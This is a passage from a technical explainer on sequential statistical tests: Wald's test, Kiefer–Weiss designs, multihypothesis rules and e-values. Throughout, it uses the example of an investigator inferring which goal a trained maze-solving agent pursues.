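For a test with both boundaries, the investigator runs a second boosted test in the opposite direction and accepts the null hypothesis when that test rejects the alternative. This keeps both error rates within their limits, and in all the reported simulations it needed fewer observations than a test using Wald's approximate boundaries. With two-way choices, sometimes no boosting factor makes the expected multiplier exactly 1, as in an example with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. The test then stays somewhat stricter than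 necessary unless the investigator adds a random draw.

They recommend exact boundaries over boosting when the investigator can calculate them, as at the fork. An older correction by David Siegmund, which moves the boundaries inward to allow for the expected overshoot, needed fewer observations than boosting in their comparison on normally distributed data. But it is only approximately valid, and the investigator has to recalculate its constants for each kind of data. Boosting is more useful when the probabilities change from episode to episode in ways the investigator cannot foresee.

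### Why no other test is shorter on average

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test with finite expected length and both error probabilities no higher than those of Wald's test needs at least as many observations on average, under both the null hypothesis and the alternative. At the fork, every rule with both error rates at or below 3.3 per cent needs at least 9.35 episodes on average, whichever of the two goals the agent has.

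The theorem compares Wald's test with tests that match the error rates it actually achieves. Randomly choosing whether to stop at a lead of three or four takes fewer observations on average than always waiting for four, but it also makes more errors, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

The theorem has three premises, and each can fail when the subject is a trained agent.

The test requires two simple hypotheses, meaning that each goal must imply exactly one probability for every choice. "The agent seeks cheese, with whatever competence it has" is not a simple hypothesis, because the probabilities depend on the agent's competence. If the assumed probabilities are wrong, the test loses both its optimality and its guaranteed error rate. For example, if a cheese-seeker is clumsier than assumed and takes the cheese exit only 60 per cent of the time, the test averages 13.4 episodes and wrongly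 rejects the cheese goal in 16 per cent of runs.

The standard test assumes independent observations, but if an agent remembers earlier episodes, its choices depend on one another. An investigator who knows how they depend on one another can instead multiply conditional probabilities that take the earlier choices into account. Wald's derivation of the boundaries still holds as long as the test is certain to stop, although the optimality proof no longer applies. Assuming independence where there is none is a serious mistake. Suppose the investigator runs a deterministic corner-seeker through the same maze four times, and the probability that it takes the cheese exit in that maze is 0.3. If it takes that exit once, it does so all four times, so cheese leads by four and the test wrongly rejects the corner goal. The false-rejection rate is then 30 per cent instead of 3.3.

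Observations may not be identically distributed, because mazes differ and some forks distinguish the goals better than others. The investigator can give each fork its own likelihood ratio and keep the guarantees on error rates. However, constant boundaries are no longer the best choice, because the decision to continue should depend on which forks come next. With a lead of three, it may be worth running one more episode at a strong fork, but not a long series at forks that barely distinguish the goals.

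Even when all three premises hold, the theorem applies only to the test's average length, and only for agents that have one of the two goals. It does not limit the length of a single run.

### Agents halfway between the two goals

If an agent takes each exit half the time, the lead has no tendency to rise or fall, and it reaches a boundary only through chance fluctuations. The average time to reach a lead of d in either direction is then d² episodes. For an agent with one of the two goals, it is roughly 2.5 × d. Stricter error rates therefore lengthen the test much more for the agent in between:

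| Lead required | Error rate | Average episodes, cheese- or corner-seeker | Average episodes, agent that takes each exit half the time | Fixed number of episodes needed for the same error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.3% | 6.4 | 9 | 13 |
| 4 | 3.3% | 9.3 | 16 | 19 |
| 6 | 0.62% | 14.8 | 36 | 37 |
| 8 | 0.11% | 20.0 | 64 | 53 |

With a lead of eight, the sequential test takes longer on average for the in-between agent than running a fixed 53 episodes. Even with a lead of four, the test goes beyond 19 episodes in 29 per cent of runs with this agent and beyond 60 in 1 per cent. The extra episodes don't improve the answer, because the agent has neither goal and the test is equally likely to pick either one.

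The simplest remedy is *truncation*, setting a maximum number of episodes and going by the majority if the test hasn't stopped by then. At the fork, a maximum of 19 raises the error rate from 3.3 to 4.5 per cent, still within the 5 per cent limit. It also reduces the average length of the test from 9.35 to 8.9 episodes for an agent with one of the two goals, and from 16 to 12.3 for the agent in between. A maximum of 17 would raise the error rate to 5.03 per cent, just over the limit.

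In 1957, Jack Kiefer and Lionel Weiss asked which test has the smallest expected length for the agent that makes it longest, while keeping both error rates within their limits. In its usual solutions, the Kiefer–Weiss test has boundaries that move closer together as data accumulate, so stopping requires less evidence later in the test, and the number of observations has a fixed maximum. *Fading Boundaries* (2020) describes the test as a compromise between the length under the two hypotheses and the length in the worst case, which requires a more complex design.

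Novikov and colleagues calculated these tests numerically for two-way choices. Their method starts with a guess at the probability that makes the test longest. It then works backwards from the last possible observation, comparing the cost of stopping at each point with the cost of continuing, and adjusts the guess until it really is the worst case. For probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, the worst case is about 0.45, and there they found:

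| Permitted error rate | Fixed number of observations | Wald's test: average | Wald's test: exceeded in 1% of runs | Kiefer–Weiss test: average | Kiefer–Weiss test: exceeded in 1% of runs | Kiefer–Weiss test: maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 268 | 213 | 835 | 189 | 409 | 744 |
| 1% | 535 | 519 | 2,037 | 396 | 726 | 1,082 |
| 0.1% | 944 | 1,173 | 4,605 | 726 | 1,177 | 1,558 |

At an error rate of 5 per cent, the two tests differ only modestly in average length, but the longest runs of Wald's test are about twice as long as those of the Kiefer–Weiss test. At 0.1 per cent, they are almost four times as long. The Kiefer–Weiss test loses little efficiency when one of the two hypotheses is true. If the two permitted error rates are similar, a fixed-sample test still needs about 1.8 to 2.4 times as many observations. The Kiefer–Weiss test limits how many observations the investigator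 makes of an agent that fits neither hypothesis, but Novikov and colleagues caution that in the worst case either test is about as useful as flipping a coin.

The Kiefer–Weiss problem still assumes that the agent takes the cheese exit with some constant probability. Fauss, Poor and Zoubir (2026), in *The Nonparametric Kiefer-Weiss Problem*, drop that assumption and limit the test's expected length for every possible agent, including one whose choices depend on its history. They prove that if the stopping rule isn't randomized, the best test under this limit is an ordinary fixed-sample test. Randomizing the rule allows some improvement. Their test tracks the likelihood ratio and a budget of remaining observations. When the budget is too small to have much chance of changing the verdict, the test randomly either stops at once or continues with a budget that is large enough to do so.

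In their example, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3 and an expected length of 20, the sum of the two error rates fell from about 0.13 for the fixed-sample test to about 0.11. That is a useful gain under such a broad guarantee, but the guarantee covers only the average length, and the longest of 100,000 simulated runs took 2,150 observations. An investigator with a firm limit on the number of mazes would do better with a truncated test.

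### What the lower boundary proves

Textbooks usually say that the test "accepts" the null hypothesis when the ratio falls to the lower boundary. At the fork, this happens when the agent has taken the corner exit four more times than the other exit. The choices are then 29.6 times as probable under the corner goal as under the cheese goal, but this does not show that the agent seeks the corner. Likewise, reaching the upper boundary does not show that the agent seeks the cheese, because the agent may have neither goal and the test cannot detect this.

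Wald designed the procedure for choosing between two actions, as he describes in *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945). A manufacturer who must either ship a batch or scrap it needs a decision, and it matters little whether the defect rate equals either of the two values in the calculation. An investigator who wants to know an agent's goal, however, needs to know whether either of the two goals being tested is correct.

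Suppose an agent always turns left, and the cheese exit is on the left in a random half of the mazes. The agent has neither goal, yet the test will eventually accept one of them, with a likelihood ratio of 29.6 each time. An agent could also have a third goal that resembles one of the two being tested. If it seeks a water bottle that lies beyond the corner exit in 70 per cent of the mazes and beyond the cheese exit in the rest, and it always finds the bottle, its record will look just like a corner-seeker's. The test will then accept the corner goal 96.7 per cent of the time. In CoinRun, a test of "get the coin" against "reach the wall" would have favoured the wall, though the agent was seeking neither.

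A run of more than 60 episodes suggests that neither goal fits, because the test lasts that long in only about 7 runs in 100,000 with a cheese-seeker or a corner-seeker. This check would usually miss the agent that always turns left, which goes beyond 60 episodes in just 1 per cent of runs. It cannot distinguish the water-seeking agent from a corner-seeker, because the two make their choices at the fork with exactly the same probabilities. To detect the water-seeking agent, the investigator has to record where the water bottle lies in each maze and add it to the list of goals, which requires a test of three or more hypotheses.

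## Sequential tests among three or more goals

Wald's test needs only two boundaries because a single number, the likelihood ratio, summarizes all the evidence in the record about which of two goals the agent has. With three candidate goals, such as cheese, corner and water, the investigator has to track two likelihood ratios, cheese to corner and cheese to water, which together determine the ratio of corner to water. The evidence is then a point on a plane, and the stopping rule has to divide that plane into a region for each verdict and a region for continuing the test. Each further goal adds one dimension, so a test among ten goals has to divide a nine-dimensional space in the same way.

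Running a separate Wald test for each pair of goals doesn't solve this problem, because the tests stop at different times. Cheese may beat the corner early, water may beat cheese later, and the corner may beat water later still, which leaves no winner.

In principle, the investigator can calculate the best rule by assigning a penalty to each episode and each wrong verdict, giving every goal a starting weight, and working backwards from the last possible episode, as in the Kiefer–Weiss calculation. The resulting boundaries are curves that depend on all the penalties and weights, and each added goal multiplies the number of points to calculate. Chernoff (1973) reported in *Approaches in Sequential Design of Experiments* that this approach had worked on very few problems, all rather simple. A common shortcut was to decide after each result as if at most one more experiment were possible. Chernoff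 thought that this often seemed satisfactory, but noted that people seldom compared it with the optimal procedure. Most practical tests use simpler rules that come close to the optimum when the permitted error rates are small.

### A third exit at the fork

Suppose the fork has a third exit, which leads to a water bottle. Under each goal, the agent takes the exit that leads to that goal with probability 0.6 and each of the other two with probability 0.2. The Boltzmann rule gives these probabilities at β = 1.10, because exp(1.10) ≈ 3 and 3/(3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6.

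Any choice is three times as probable under the goal it serves as under either of the others. If the three goals start with equal weights, Bayes' rule gives the cheese goal the following *posterior weight* after c cheese choices, k corner choices and w water choices:

weight of cheese = 3^c / (3^c + 3^k + 3^w)

| Choices of cheese, corner, water | Weight of cheese | Likelihood ratio against the closest rival |
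|---|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0 | 0.931 | 27 |
| 4, 1, 1 | 0.931 | 27 |
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.953 | 27 |
| 5, 1, 1 | 0.976 | 81 |
| 5, 4, 0 | 0.748 | 3 |

The weight depends on all the rivals, while the likelihood ratio in the last column depends only on the closest one. With counts of 4, 1 and 1, each rival has 1/27 of cheese's support. With counts of 4, 1 and 0, the water goal has only 1/81, which is enough to raise cheese's weight above 0.95.

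### Stopping on a weight or on a lead

In 1994, Baum and Veeravalli proposed the multihypothesis sequential probability ratio test, which stops as soon as one goal's posterior weight passes a threshold and accepts that goal. If the threshold is 0.95, on average at most 5 per cent of verdicts are wrong, however many goals are on the list. The goals can also have different thresholds. If a goal's threshold is 1/(1 + A), the average probability of accepting it wrongly is at most A times its starting weight.

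These are averages over the starting weights, so the error rate can still be high for a goal that starts with little weight. Suppose cheese starts with 0.9 and the other two goals with 0.05 each. A single cheese choice raises the weight of cheese to 2.7/2.8 = 0.964, and the test stops. A corner-seeker opens with a cheese choice 20 per cent of the time, so the test declares at least a fifth of corner-seekers to be cheese-seekers. The average error rate stays within the 5 per cent limit only because corner-seekers have so little starting weight. With equal weights at the symmetrical fork, the limit applies to each goal separately.

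A second kind of rule compares the leading goal with its rivals one at a time. It stops when the leader's likelihood ratio against every rival has reached a threshold T. Armitage proposed comparing hypotheses in pairs in 1950, and Lorden and later Dragalin, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli worked out how well such tests perform. Nitinawarat and Veeravalli (2013), in *Controlled Sensing for Sequential Multihypothesis Testing with Controlled Markovian Observations*, prefer a version that needs no starting weights. If M is the number of goals, they give this bound for the probability of a wrong verdict, whichever goal is true:

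error rate ≤ (M − 1)/T

By Wald's argument about his upper boundary, a corner-seeker receives a verdict of cheese with probability at most 1/T. The same is true of each of the other M − 2 wrong verdicts, so the total probability of a wrong verdict is at most (M − 1)/T. For three goals and a limit of 5 per cent, T has to be 40. A lead of three gives a ratio of only 27, so the test stops at a lead of four over both rivals, where the ratio is 81.

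Some errors are more serious than others, and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules*, allows a separate threshold for each way of mistaking one hypothesis for another. In target detection, his example, a false alarm often has to be far less likely than a missed target. An investigator who plans to release the agent if the test identifies it as a cheese-seeker could require a ratio of 100 to accept cheese over the corner and a ratio of 20 for every other comparison. These ratios require leads of five and three, respectively. The test would then mistake a corner-seeker for a cheese-seeker at most 1 per cent of the time.

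For an agent with one of the three goals, the rules perform as follows at the fork:

| Stop when one goal has | Upper limit on the error rate | Actual error rate | Average number of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a lead of three over each rival | 7.4% | 5.4% | 8.1 |
| a posterior weight of 0.95 | 5% | 3.9% | 9.2 |
| a lead of four over each rival | 2.5% | 1.8% | 11.4 |

Of the three rules, the weight rule needs the fewest episodes to guarantee an error rate of at most 5 per cent. The pairwise rule has to wait for a lead of four to give the same guarantee, which takes about two more episodes. Its error rate is then much lower than the investigator asked for, again because the lead can only change in whole steps.

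An investigator who fixes the number of episodes in advance and picks the most frequently used exit, breaking ties at random, needs 18 episodes for an error rate of 3.9 per cent. The weight rule needs half as many on average. Baum and Veeravalli reported that, in their examples with normally distributed data, their test needed on average between a third and a half as many observations as a Bayesian test of fixed length.

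### The nearest rival sets the pace

With two goals, the average length of Wald's test is roughly the log of the threshold divided by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With more goals, each rival has its own divergence from the true goal, and the smallest one determines the length:

average number of episodes ≈ ln T / (divergence from the true goal to its nearest rival)

Nitinawarat and Veeravalli state the result for independent observations. As the permitted error rate goes to zero, the ratio of the shortest possible average test length to the formula's value approaches 1. The pairwise rule and the posterior-weight rule are both optimal in this first-order sense under every hypothesis at once.

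At the three-exit fork, a cheese-seeker has a divergence of 0.6 × ln 3 + 0.2 × ln(1/3) = 0.439 nats per episode from each of the other goals. For a lead of four, the formula gives ln 81/0.439 = 10.0 episodes, while the true average is 11.4. The formula doesn't account for cheese having two equally close rivals, both of which must fall behind before the test can stop. Tartakovsky recounts a sharper result that Lorden proved for independent observations. If the thresholds accurately allow for overshoot, the pairwise test's average length exceeds the smallest possible average by an amount that shrinks to zero.

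Now suppose the investigator adds a fourth goal, "find any food". Some crumbs lie beyond the corner exit, so this goal predicts the cheese, corner and water exits with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the agent is a cheese-seeker, the divergence to the new goal is:

0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.2) = 0.028 nats

With four goals and a limit of 5 per cent, T is 3/0.05 = 60 and ln T is 4.09. The formula gives about 9 episodes for the cheese goal to beat the corner and water goals, but about 145 for it to beat the food goal. Adding many distant goals lengthens the test far less than adding one close rival. Going from three goals to 30 at the same distance from the truth would raise T from 40 to 580, but would increase ln T by a factor of only 1.7.

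The same rule applies to detecting the water-seeking agent from the two-exit fork, whose bottle lies beyond the corner exit in 70 per cent of the mazes. The investigator can detect this agent by recording where the bottle is and adding water to the list of goals, but the water and corner goals make different predictions only in the other 30 per cent of mazes. If the agent always goes to the bottle, each of those mazes multiplies the ratio of water to corner by 7/3. Reaching a threshold of 40 takes five of them, or about 17 mazes in all. Placing the bottle beyond the cheese exit more often would speed this up, but placing it there every time would make water indistinguishable from cheese.

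Nitinawarat and Veeravalli show that when thresholds are unequal, the time needed under a given hypothesis depends on the permitted probability of wrongly accepting that hypothesis. If the investigator demands a lead of five before accepting cheese, tests of cheese-seekers become longer, while tests of corner-seekers hardly change because most of them end by accepting the corner.

When several kinds of maze are available, the investigator can also use the nearest-rival rule to choose which to run next. Chernoff published a design for this in 1959, reprinted as *Sequential Design of Experiments* (Chernoff, 1992). After each episode, the investigator finds the leading goal and draws the next test at random from the mixture of tests that maximises the average divergence from the leader to its closest rival. Suppose one kind of maze separates cheese from corner at 0.439 nats but not cheese from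 water, and another kind does the reverse. If cheese leads, the best mixture is half of each, which gives 0.22 nats against both rivals, whereas running only one kind would never separate cheese from one of them. An early lead may be mistaken, so Nitinawarat and Veeravalli add occasional episodes, at ever longer intervals, in which they choose the test without regard to the leader. Chernoff proved his procedure asymptotically optimal for finitely many hypotheses, and Albert (1961), in *The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature*, extended the results to infinitely many. Asymptotic optimality guarantees little about short experiments. Meeter, Pirie and Blot (1968), in *A Comparison of Two Model-Discrimination Criteria*, improved the procedure's results with minor modifications. In *Active hypothesis testing in unknown environments using recurrent neural networks*,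 Stamatelis and Kalouptsidis (2023) simulated a problem with four hypotheses and two sensors. With ten observations per run, a neural network trained to choose the tests made errors in 15.2 per cent of runs, against 16.2 per cent for a modified Chernoff test. With 100 observations, the network's error rate was 0.08 per cent, 16 times that of the Chernoff test.

### Choices that depend on each other, and goals with a range of probabilities

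The results so far assume independent episodes and one exact set of probabilities per goal. Tartakovsky drops both assumptions. For dependent data, he uses conditional probabilities, and the error bounds still hold unchanged, as they do for Wald's test.

For the pairwise test to be optimal, the log likelihood ratio between the true goal and each rival, divided by the number of episodes, must also converge to a positive number, which takes the place of the divergence. It must converge fast enough, because otherwise an occasional record may stay misleading for so long that the test's average length is infinite. Tartakovsky's condition, *r-complete convergence*, requires the probabilities that this average is far from its limit after n episodes to have a finite sum over n, even when later episodes are weighted more heavily. The pairwise test is then optimal to first order for the average length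 and also for higher powers of the length, which give more weight to very long runs. Tartakovsky also covers evidence that builds up at a changing rate, as it would if the mazes became more or less informative over time, provided it grows faster than the logarithm of n.

A goal that allows a range of probabilities, such as "the agent seeks the corner and takes its exit at least 40 per cent of the time", is a *composite hypothesis*. Tartakovsky tests such a goal with a ratio. For the corner goal, the numerator is the record's average probability over all the goals and all their permitted probabilities, with weights that the investigator chooses beforehand. The denominator is the record's probability under the permitted version of the corner goal that fits it best. The test rejects the corner goal when the ratio reaches A, and it accepts a goal once it has rejected all the others. The best-fitting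 version of the true goal always fits the record at least as well as the true version does, so the probability of accepting any particular wrong goal is at most 1/A for every version of the true goal.

Using the best fit in the numerator as well gives the *generalized likelihood ratio*. The error bound then no longer follows, because fitting the numerator to the same data it is supposed to predict inflates it. Tartakovsky (2014), in *Nearly optimal sequential tests of composite hypotheses revisited*, considers it practically impossible to choose thresholds that guarantee given error rates for such tests. An adaptive version allows guaranteed error rates by predicting each observation from estimates based only on earlier ones. It loses some information, but both versions are asymptotically optimal.

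Allowing a range of probabilities brings the nearest rival closer. If a cheese-seeker takes the three exits with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the closest corner-seeker within the 40 per cent limit takes them with probabilities of 0.45, 0.4 and 0.15. The divergence is 0.092 nats instead of 0.439, so ruling out every corner-seeker within the limit takes almost five times as long. Without any limit, the divergence would be zero, because a corner-seeker could then have the same probabilities as the cheese-seeker. Tartakovsky deals with this by leaving an *indifference zone* between the hypotheses, a set of probabilities for which any verdict is acceptable because the difference is unimportant or too small to detect.

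### Selecting a goal or eliminating goals

All the rules above select one goal, so they cannot stop until the evidence sufficiently favors the leading goal over its nearest rival. In the example with the food goal, about ten episodes are usually enough to rule out the corner and water goals in favor of cheese, but distinguishing cheese from food takes well over a hundred. An investigator who only needs to know whether the agent seeks the corner can therefore stop early. An *elimination* procedure discards each goal as soon as the ratio favoring some rival over it is large enough, and reports the goals that remain. Each elimination adds another chance of a false rejection, so the thresholds have to account for this added risk.

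If an elimination procedure drops discarded goals from the comparison, at least one goal always survives, because no other remaining goal can beat the best-supported one. A single survivor, like the goal that Wald's test accepts, may therefore fit the agent's behavior poorly and still fit it better than the other goals on the list.

Some goals imply the same predictions in every available test. If the cheese is the only yellow object in the mazes, "seek cheese" and "seek yellow objects" imply the same probabilities, so their likelihood ratio stays at 1. With equal starting weights, neither can have a posterior weight above 0.5. A test that has to choose between them will never stop if the agent seeks cheese. Before the first episode, the investigator should merge such goals into one hypothesis and report the result as "the agent seeks cheese or yellow objects, and these mazes cannot distinguish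 the two". If the weight rule is in use, the report should also give the merged hypothesis's starting weight, because merging two goals with weights of 0.25 each produces one hypothesis with a weight of 0.5.

If two goals are close but not identical, the investigator has to decide whether the difference matters. If it doesn't, the investigator can merge them too, as a composite hypothesis. If it does, the formula estimates how long it will take to separate them, and an investigator who can't run 145 episodes can set a maximum and report both goals as unrejected. That report should include the likelihood ratio between them, the number of episodes in which their predictions differed, and the kind of maze that would tell them apart, such as one with a yellow block far from the cheese.

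## E-values and e-processes

Wald's test and its extensions to several goals keep their error rates if the investigator follows a stopping rule set before the first episode. The investigator may depart from that rule because the computing budget runs out, a colleague asks for another fifty mazes, or the record looks odd and the investigator wants to try a different kind of fork. An anytime-valid test keeps its stated error rate whatever the reason for stopping or continuing.

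Such tests rest on the *e-value*, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Large e-values are evidence against the null. The statistic can depend on one choice at the fork or on a thousand. It doesn't have to be a likelihood ratio, and even the constant 1 is an e-value, although it can never provide evidence against the null.

The definition is easiest to understand as a bet. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, describe a game in which a forecaster states probabilities and a sceptic tries to make money by betting against them. At the fork, the corner goal supplies the forecast, which is 0.3 for the cheese exit and 0.7 for the corner exit. Before an episode, the investigator pays one coin for a ticket that returns one amount if the agent chooses the cheese and another if it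 chooses the corner. The ticket is fair if it returns one coin on average when the forecast is right:

0.3 × (payment for cheese) + 0.7 × (payment for corner) = 1

Suppose a corner-seeker is forecast to choose the cheese with probability 0.3 and the corner with probability 0.7. A one-coin ticket that pays 7/3 coins for cheese and 3/7 for the corner is then fair, as is one that pays 10/3 for cheese and nothing for the corner. If the agent is a corner-seeker, no series of fair tickets makes money on average. An investigator who turns one coin into twenty has therefore either been lucky or bet against a forecast that is false.

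Every fair ticket is also a likelihood ratio. If we write the payments as q/0.3 and r/0.7, the fairness equation becomes q + r = 1, so q and r are the probabilities of the two exits under some alternative hypothesis. Choosing a ticket therefore means choosing an alternative to bet on. The ticket that pays 7/3 and 3/7 is a bet on the cheese goal, with q = 0.7.

Suppose the investigator starts with one coin and spends all the money on each new ticket. The money after n episodes is the product of the payments so far. This product is a *test martingale*, a nonnegative process that starts at 1 and whose expected next value, given everything seen so far, equals its present value. An *e-process* is a running statistic that is an e-value at every stopping time. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* gives an equivalent condition: for each distribution the null allows, there is a test martingale that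 the statistic never exceeds. If the null allows only one distribution, as at the fork, the investigator loses nothing by using only test martingales. Other e-processes matter when the null is composite, such as a goal pursued with unknown competence.

### Ville's inequality

Let p(x) be the probability of choice x under the null hypothesis and q(x) its probability under the alternative. Each episode multiplies the running likelihood ratio M by q(x)/p(x). If the null is true, the expected multiplier is:

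Σ p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = Σ q(x) = 1

The expected value of M after the next episode therefore equals its current value. Since M starts at 1, its expected value after any fixed number of episodes is 1. This holds even if the probabilities depend on earlier choices, because the argument applies to one episode at a time.

Now suppose the investigator stops betting and keeps the money as soon as M reaches 1/alpha. Before that point every ticket is fair, and afterwards the money doesn't change, so its expected value after n episodes is still 1. If M has reached 1/alpha by then, the investigator holds at least 1/alpha. Otherwise the investigator holds at least zero. It follows that:

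1 ≥ (1/alpha) × P(M has reached 1/alpha by episode n)

so the probability is at most alpha. This is true for every n, so the probability that M *ever* reaches 1/alpha is also at most alpha. The French mathematician Jean Ville published this inequality in 1939. It allows an investigator to look after every episode, without any limit on their number, and reject the null hypothesis whenever M is at or above 1/alpha.

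For alpha = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so the investigator again rejects the corner goal at a lead of four. If the agent is a corner-seeker, the money either reaches 29.6 and stays there or shrinks towards zero. Its average has to be 1, so it reaches 29.6 with probability 1/29.6 = (3/7)^4, and an unlimited run therefore falsely rejects the corner goal 3.4 per cent of the time.

A cheese-seeker's lead grows by an average of 0.4 per episode, so it triggers the rejection after an average of 4/0.4 = 10 episodes. The rejection comes within four episodes in 24 per cent of runs, within ten in 70 per cent and within twenty in 92 per cent.

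### Growth as the measure of power

All fair tickets limit false rejections in the same way, so the investigator can choose among them by how quickly they make money when the null is false. These are the results for a cheese-seeker:

| Probability of cheese the ticket bets on | Payment for cheese | Payment for corner | Average payment | Average log payment | Money after seven cheese and three corner choices |
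|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 0.257 | 13.0 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 0.43 | 1.76 | 0.339 | 29.6 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.14 | 2.14 | 0.185 | 6.4 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 0 | 2.33 | −∞ | 0 |

The ticket with the highest average payment is the worst one to keep buying. After ten episodes, an investigator who always bets everything on cheese has about 4,800 coins on average, but all of that money comes from the 2.8 per cent of runs where the agent never takes the corner exit. In the other runs, the investigator loses everything and can't recover.

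The money is a product of payments, so its logarithm is a sum, and the average log payment sets the long-run growth rate. The best ticket is based on the agent's true probabilities, and its growth rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here 0.339 nats per episode. No e-process can grow faster in the long run. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* also proves the stronger result that, at any stopping time a cheese-seeker is certain to reach, no other e-process has a higher expected logarithm than the likelihood ratio.

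Growth also predicts the length of the test, which is again roughly the log of the threshold divided by the divergence. Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) show in *Bayes, E-values, and Testing* that the error of this approximation is of order √(ln b) for a threshold b, under conditions on the log likelihood ratios. At the fork, the approximation gives 8.8 episodes, while the true average is ten.

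Koning (2026), in *How e-values generalize hypothesis testing*, argues that log growth is not always the right standard, because the right measure depends on what the investigator will do with the evidence. If there will be only one batch of data and a verdict requires an e-value of at least 20, then a result of 200 is no more useful than 20, and the investigator should maximise the probability of reaching 20. Koning considers log growth attractive for long series of independent observations. A simulated maze agent fits this case, since more episodes are easy to run.

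### Betting when the alternative is unknown

An investigator rarely knows how often the agent would take the cheese exit if its goal is not the corner. If the true rate is 0.5, the ticket for a bet on 0.7 has a growth rate of zero. Its value will still reach 20 eventually, but the average waiting time is infinite.

A *mixture* splits the initial coin among several alternatives. Suppose the investigator puts a third of a coin into each of three accounts, which bet on rates of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and never moves money between them. Each account is fair, so the total is fair too. After nine cheese choices in ten episodes, a whole coin bet on 0.7 would have grown to 879 coins, and the mixture to 1,254. After 25 cheese choices in 50, a coin bet on 0.7 would still be worth one coin, but the mixture would be worth 26, enough to reject the corner goal. The mixture always holds at least a third of what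 the best of its three bets would have earned with the whole coin. Its logarithm is therefore at most ln 3 = 1.1 nats lower than that bet's, a gap that takes about three episodes with a cheese-seeker to make up. Ramdas and colleagues stress that the weights don't have to represent beliefs or frequencies, although a Bayesian would call the result a Bayes factor.

A *plug-in* bet instead estimates the rate from earlier episodes and uses the ticket for that estimate. One simple rule estimates the rate as (c + 1)/(n + 2) after c cheese choices in n episodes, so the estimate starts at 1/2 and moves to 2/3 if the first choice is cheese. Four cheese choices in a row bring the bet's value to 24.7, which is enough to reject. After five cheese choices in six episodes, its value is 14.0, compared with 29.6 for the 0.7 ticket, because the plug-in bet has to learn the rate.

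The loss from not knowing the best bet in advance soon becomes small relative to the evidence. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan, 2026) uses a rule by Cover and Ordentlich that, with two exits, amounts to betting on (c + 1/2)/(n + 1). Whatever the agent does, this rule falls at most ln(n + 1)/2 + ln 2 nats behind the best fixed bet chosen in hindsight. After 100 episodes that limit is 3.0 nats, while the evidence from a cheese-seeking agent averages 34 nats.

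Plug-in bets can also reject the corner goal for the wrong reason. If the agent takes the corner exit in all of its first 17 episodes, the simple rule's e-value reaches 23.9 and the test rejects. The null hypothesis was that a corner-seeker takes the cheese exit 30 per cent of the time, and this agent evidently takes it less often, but only because it goes to the corner more reliably than assumed. To avoid this, the investigator can bet only on cheese-exit rates above 0.3 and buy the ticket that pays 1 either way whenever the estimate is lower. The investigator then loses money on average if the agent is better at reaching the corner than assumed.

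### Choosing the next maze from past results

An investigator who has several kinds of maze will want to use the early results to choose among them. Sandoval and colleagues prove that choosing this way does not affect the false-rejection rate, provided the investigator fixes the bet before seeing the outcome. Their setting has several sources of data, called arms, and the null hypothesis covers every arm. For the maze agent, an arm is a kind of maze, and the null is that the agent behaves like a corner-seeker in all of them. At each step the investigator uses the results so far to pick an arm, and sees only that arm's outcome.

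The proof repeats the one-episode argument. Whichever maze the investigator picks, the ticket for that maze has an expected payment of at most 1 given the past, so the expected value of the running product can't rise. Suppose that at a stronger fork, a corner-seeker takes the cheese exit with probability 0.1 and a cheese-seeker with probability 0.9. After two cheese choices at the ordinary fork, the ratio is 5.44. The investigator then switches to the stronger fork, where a cheese choice pays 9 and a corner choice pays 1/9, and one more cheese choice raises the ratio to 49. The rejection is still valid even though the investigator switched in response to the data, because the new ticket's expected payment for a corner-seeker was 1 (0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 1).

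Brannath and Fischer point out that clinical trials with adaptive designs have used equivalent methods for decades. A trial can change its sample size or select different treatments after an interim analysis, as long as the next stage satisfies a condition on its error rate. This condition corresponds to the requirement that an e-value have an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis.

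The guarantee fails if the outcome influences the bet. Suppose the investigator watches the episodes and then discards every corner choice, on the grounds that the maze was confusing. Discarding an episode replaces its payment of 3/7 with 1, so a corner-seeker's average payment rises to 0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.4. The corner goal will then certainly be rejected eventually, even if it is true. Selecting episodes from a log that the investigator has already watched can have the same effect. Looking at a maze's layout before betting is fine if the corner-seeker's probabilities account for it.

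Choosing the best kind of maze is harder than keeping the choice valid. Chernoff's design assumes that the investigator knows the action probabilities for every goal on the list. Here the alternative is unknown, so the investigator has to learn both which maze provides the most evidence and how to bet in it. SPRUCE, an algorithm proposed by Sandoval and colleagues, runs a separate plug-in bet for each arm (here, each kind of maze) and estimates how fast the best bet there would grow. It adds an allowance for uncertainty, so that it doesn't neglect arms it has rarely tried, and picks the arm with the highest total. In the long run, its growth rate matches that of an investigator who knew the best arm and the best bet from the start. As alpha goes to zero, its expected time to rejection also matches the theoretical minimum. These results assume that outcomes within each arm are independent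 and identically distributed, and that the payoff from any single bet is limited. They give little guidance for a study of thirty episodes, most of which would go into finding out which maze is best.

### How e-processes differ from Wald's test, p-values and fixed-sample e-values

Unlike Wald's test, an e-process has no lower boundary at which it accepts the corner goal. With a corner-seeker, the ratio stays below 20 forever in 96.6 per cent of runs, so the investigator has to decide when to stop. Whenever and for whatever reason they stop, doing so cannot increase the number of false rejections.

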